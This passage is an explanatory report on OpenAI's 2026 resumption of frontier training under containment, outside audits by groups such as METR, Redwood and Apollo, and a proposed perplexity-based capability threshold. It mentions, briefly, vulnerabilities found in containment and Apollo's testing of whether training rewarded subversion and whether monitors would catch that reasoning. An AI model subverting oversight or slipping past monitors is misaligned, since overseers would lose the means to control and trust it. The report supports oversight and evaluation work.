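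OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, with added safeguards and no internet access. Later that month, Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. These findings give reason to doubt the containment argument, but they also suggest that outside checking works.

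In November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its work from the inside. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may remove confidential details from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. thezvi objects that the assessors have less access than employees, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September. Even so, testing specific claims is much closer to certification than a general review would be.

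OpenAI has since proposed that every company should have to show adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but like the average loss, it can fail to show when a model acquires a dangerous skill. It also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges. The company has published figures for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code.
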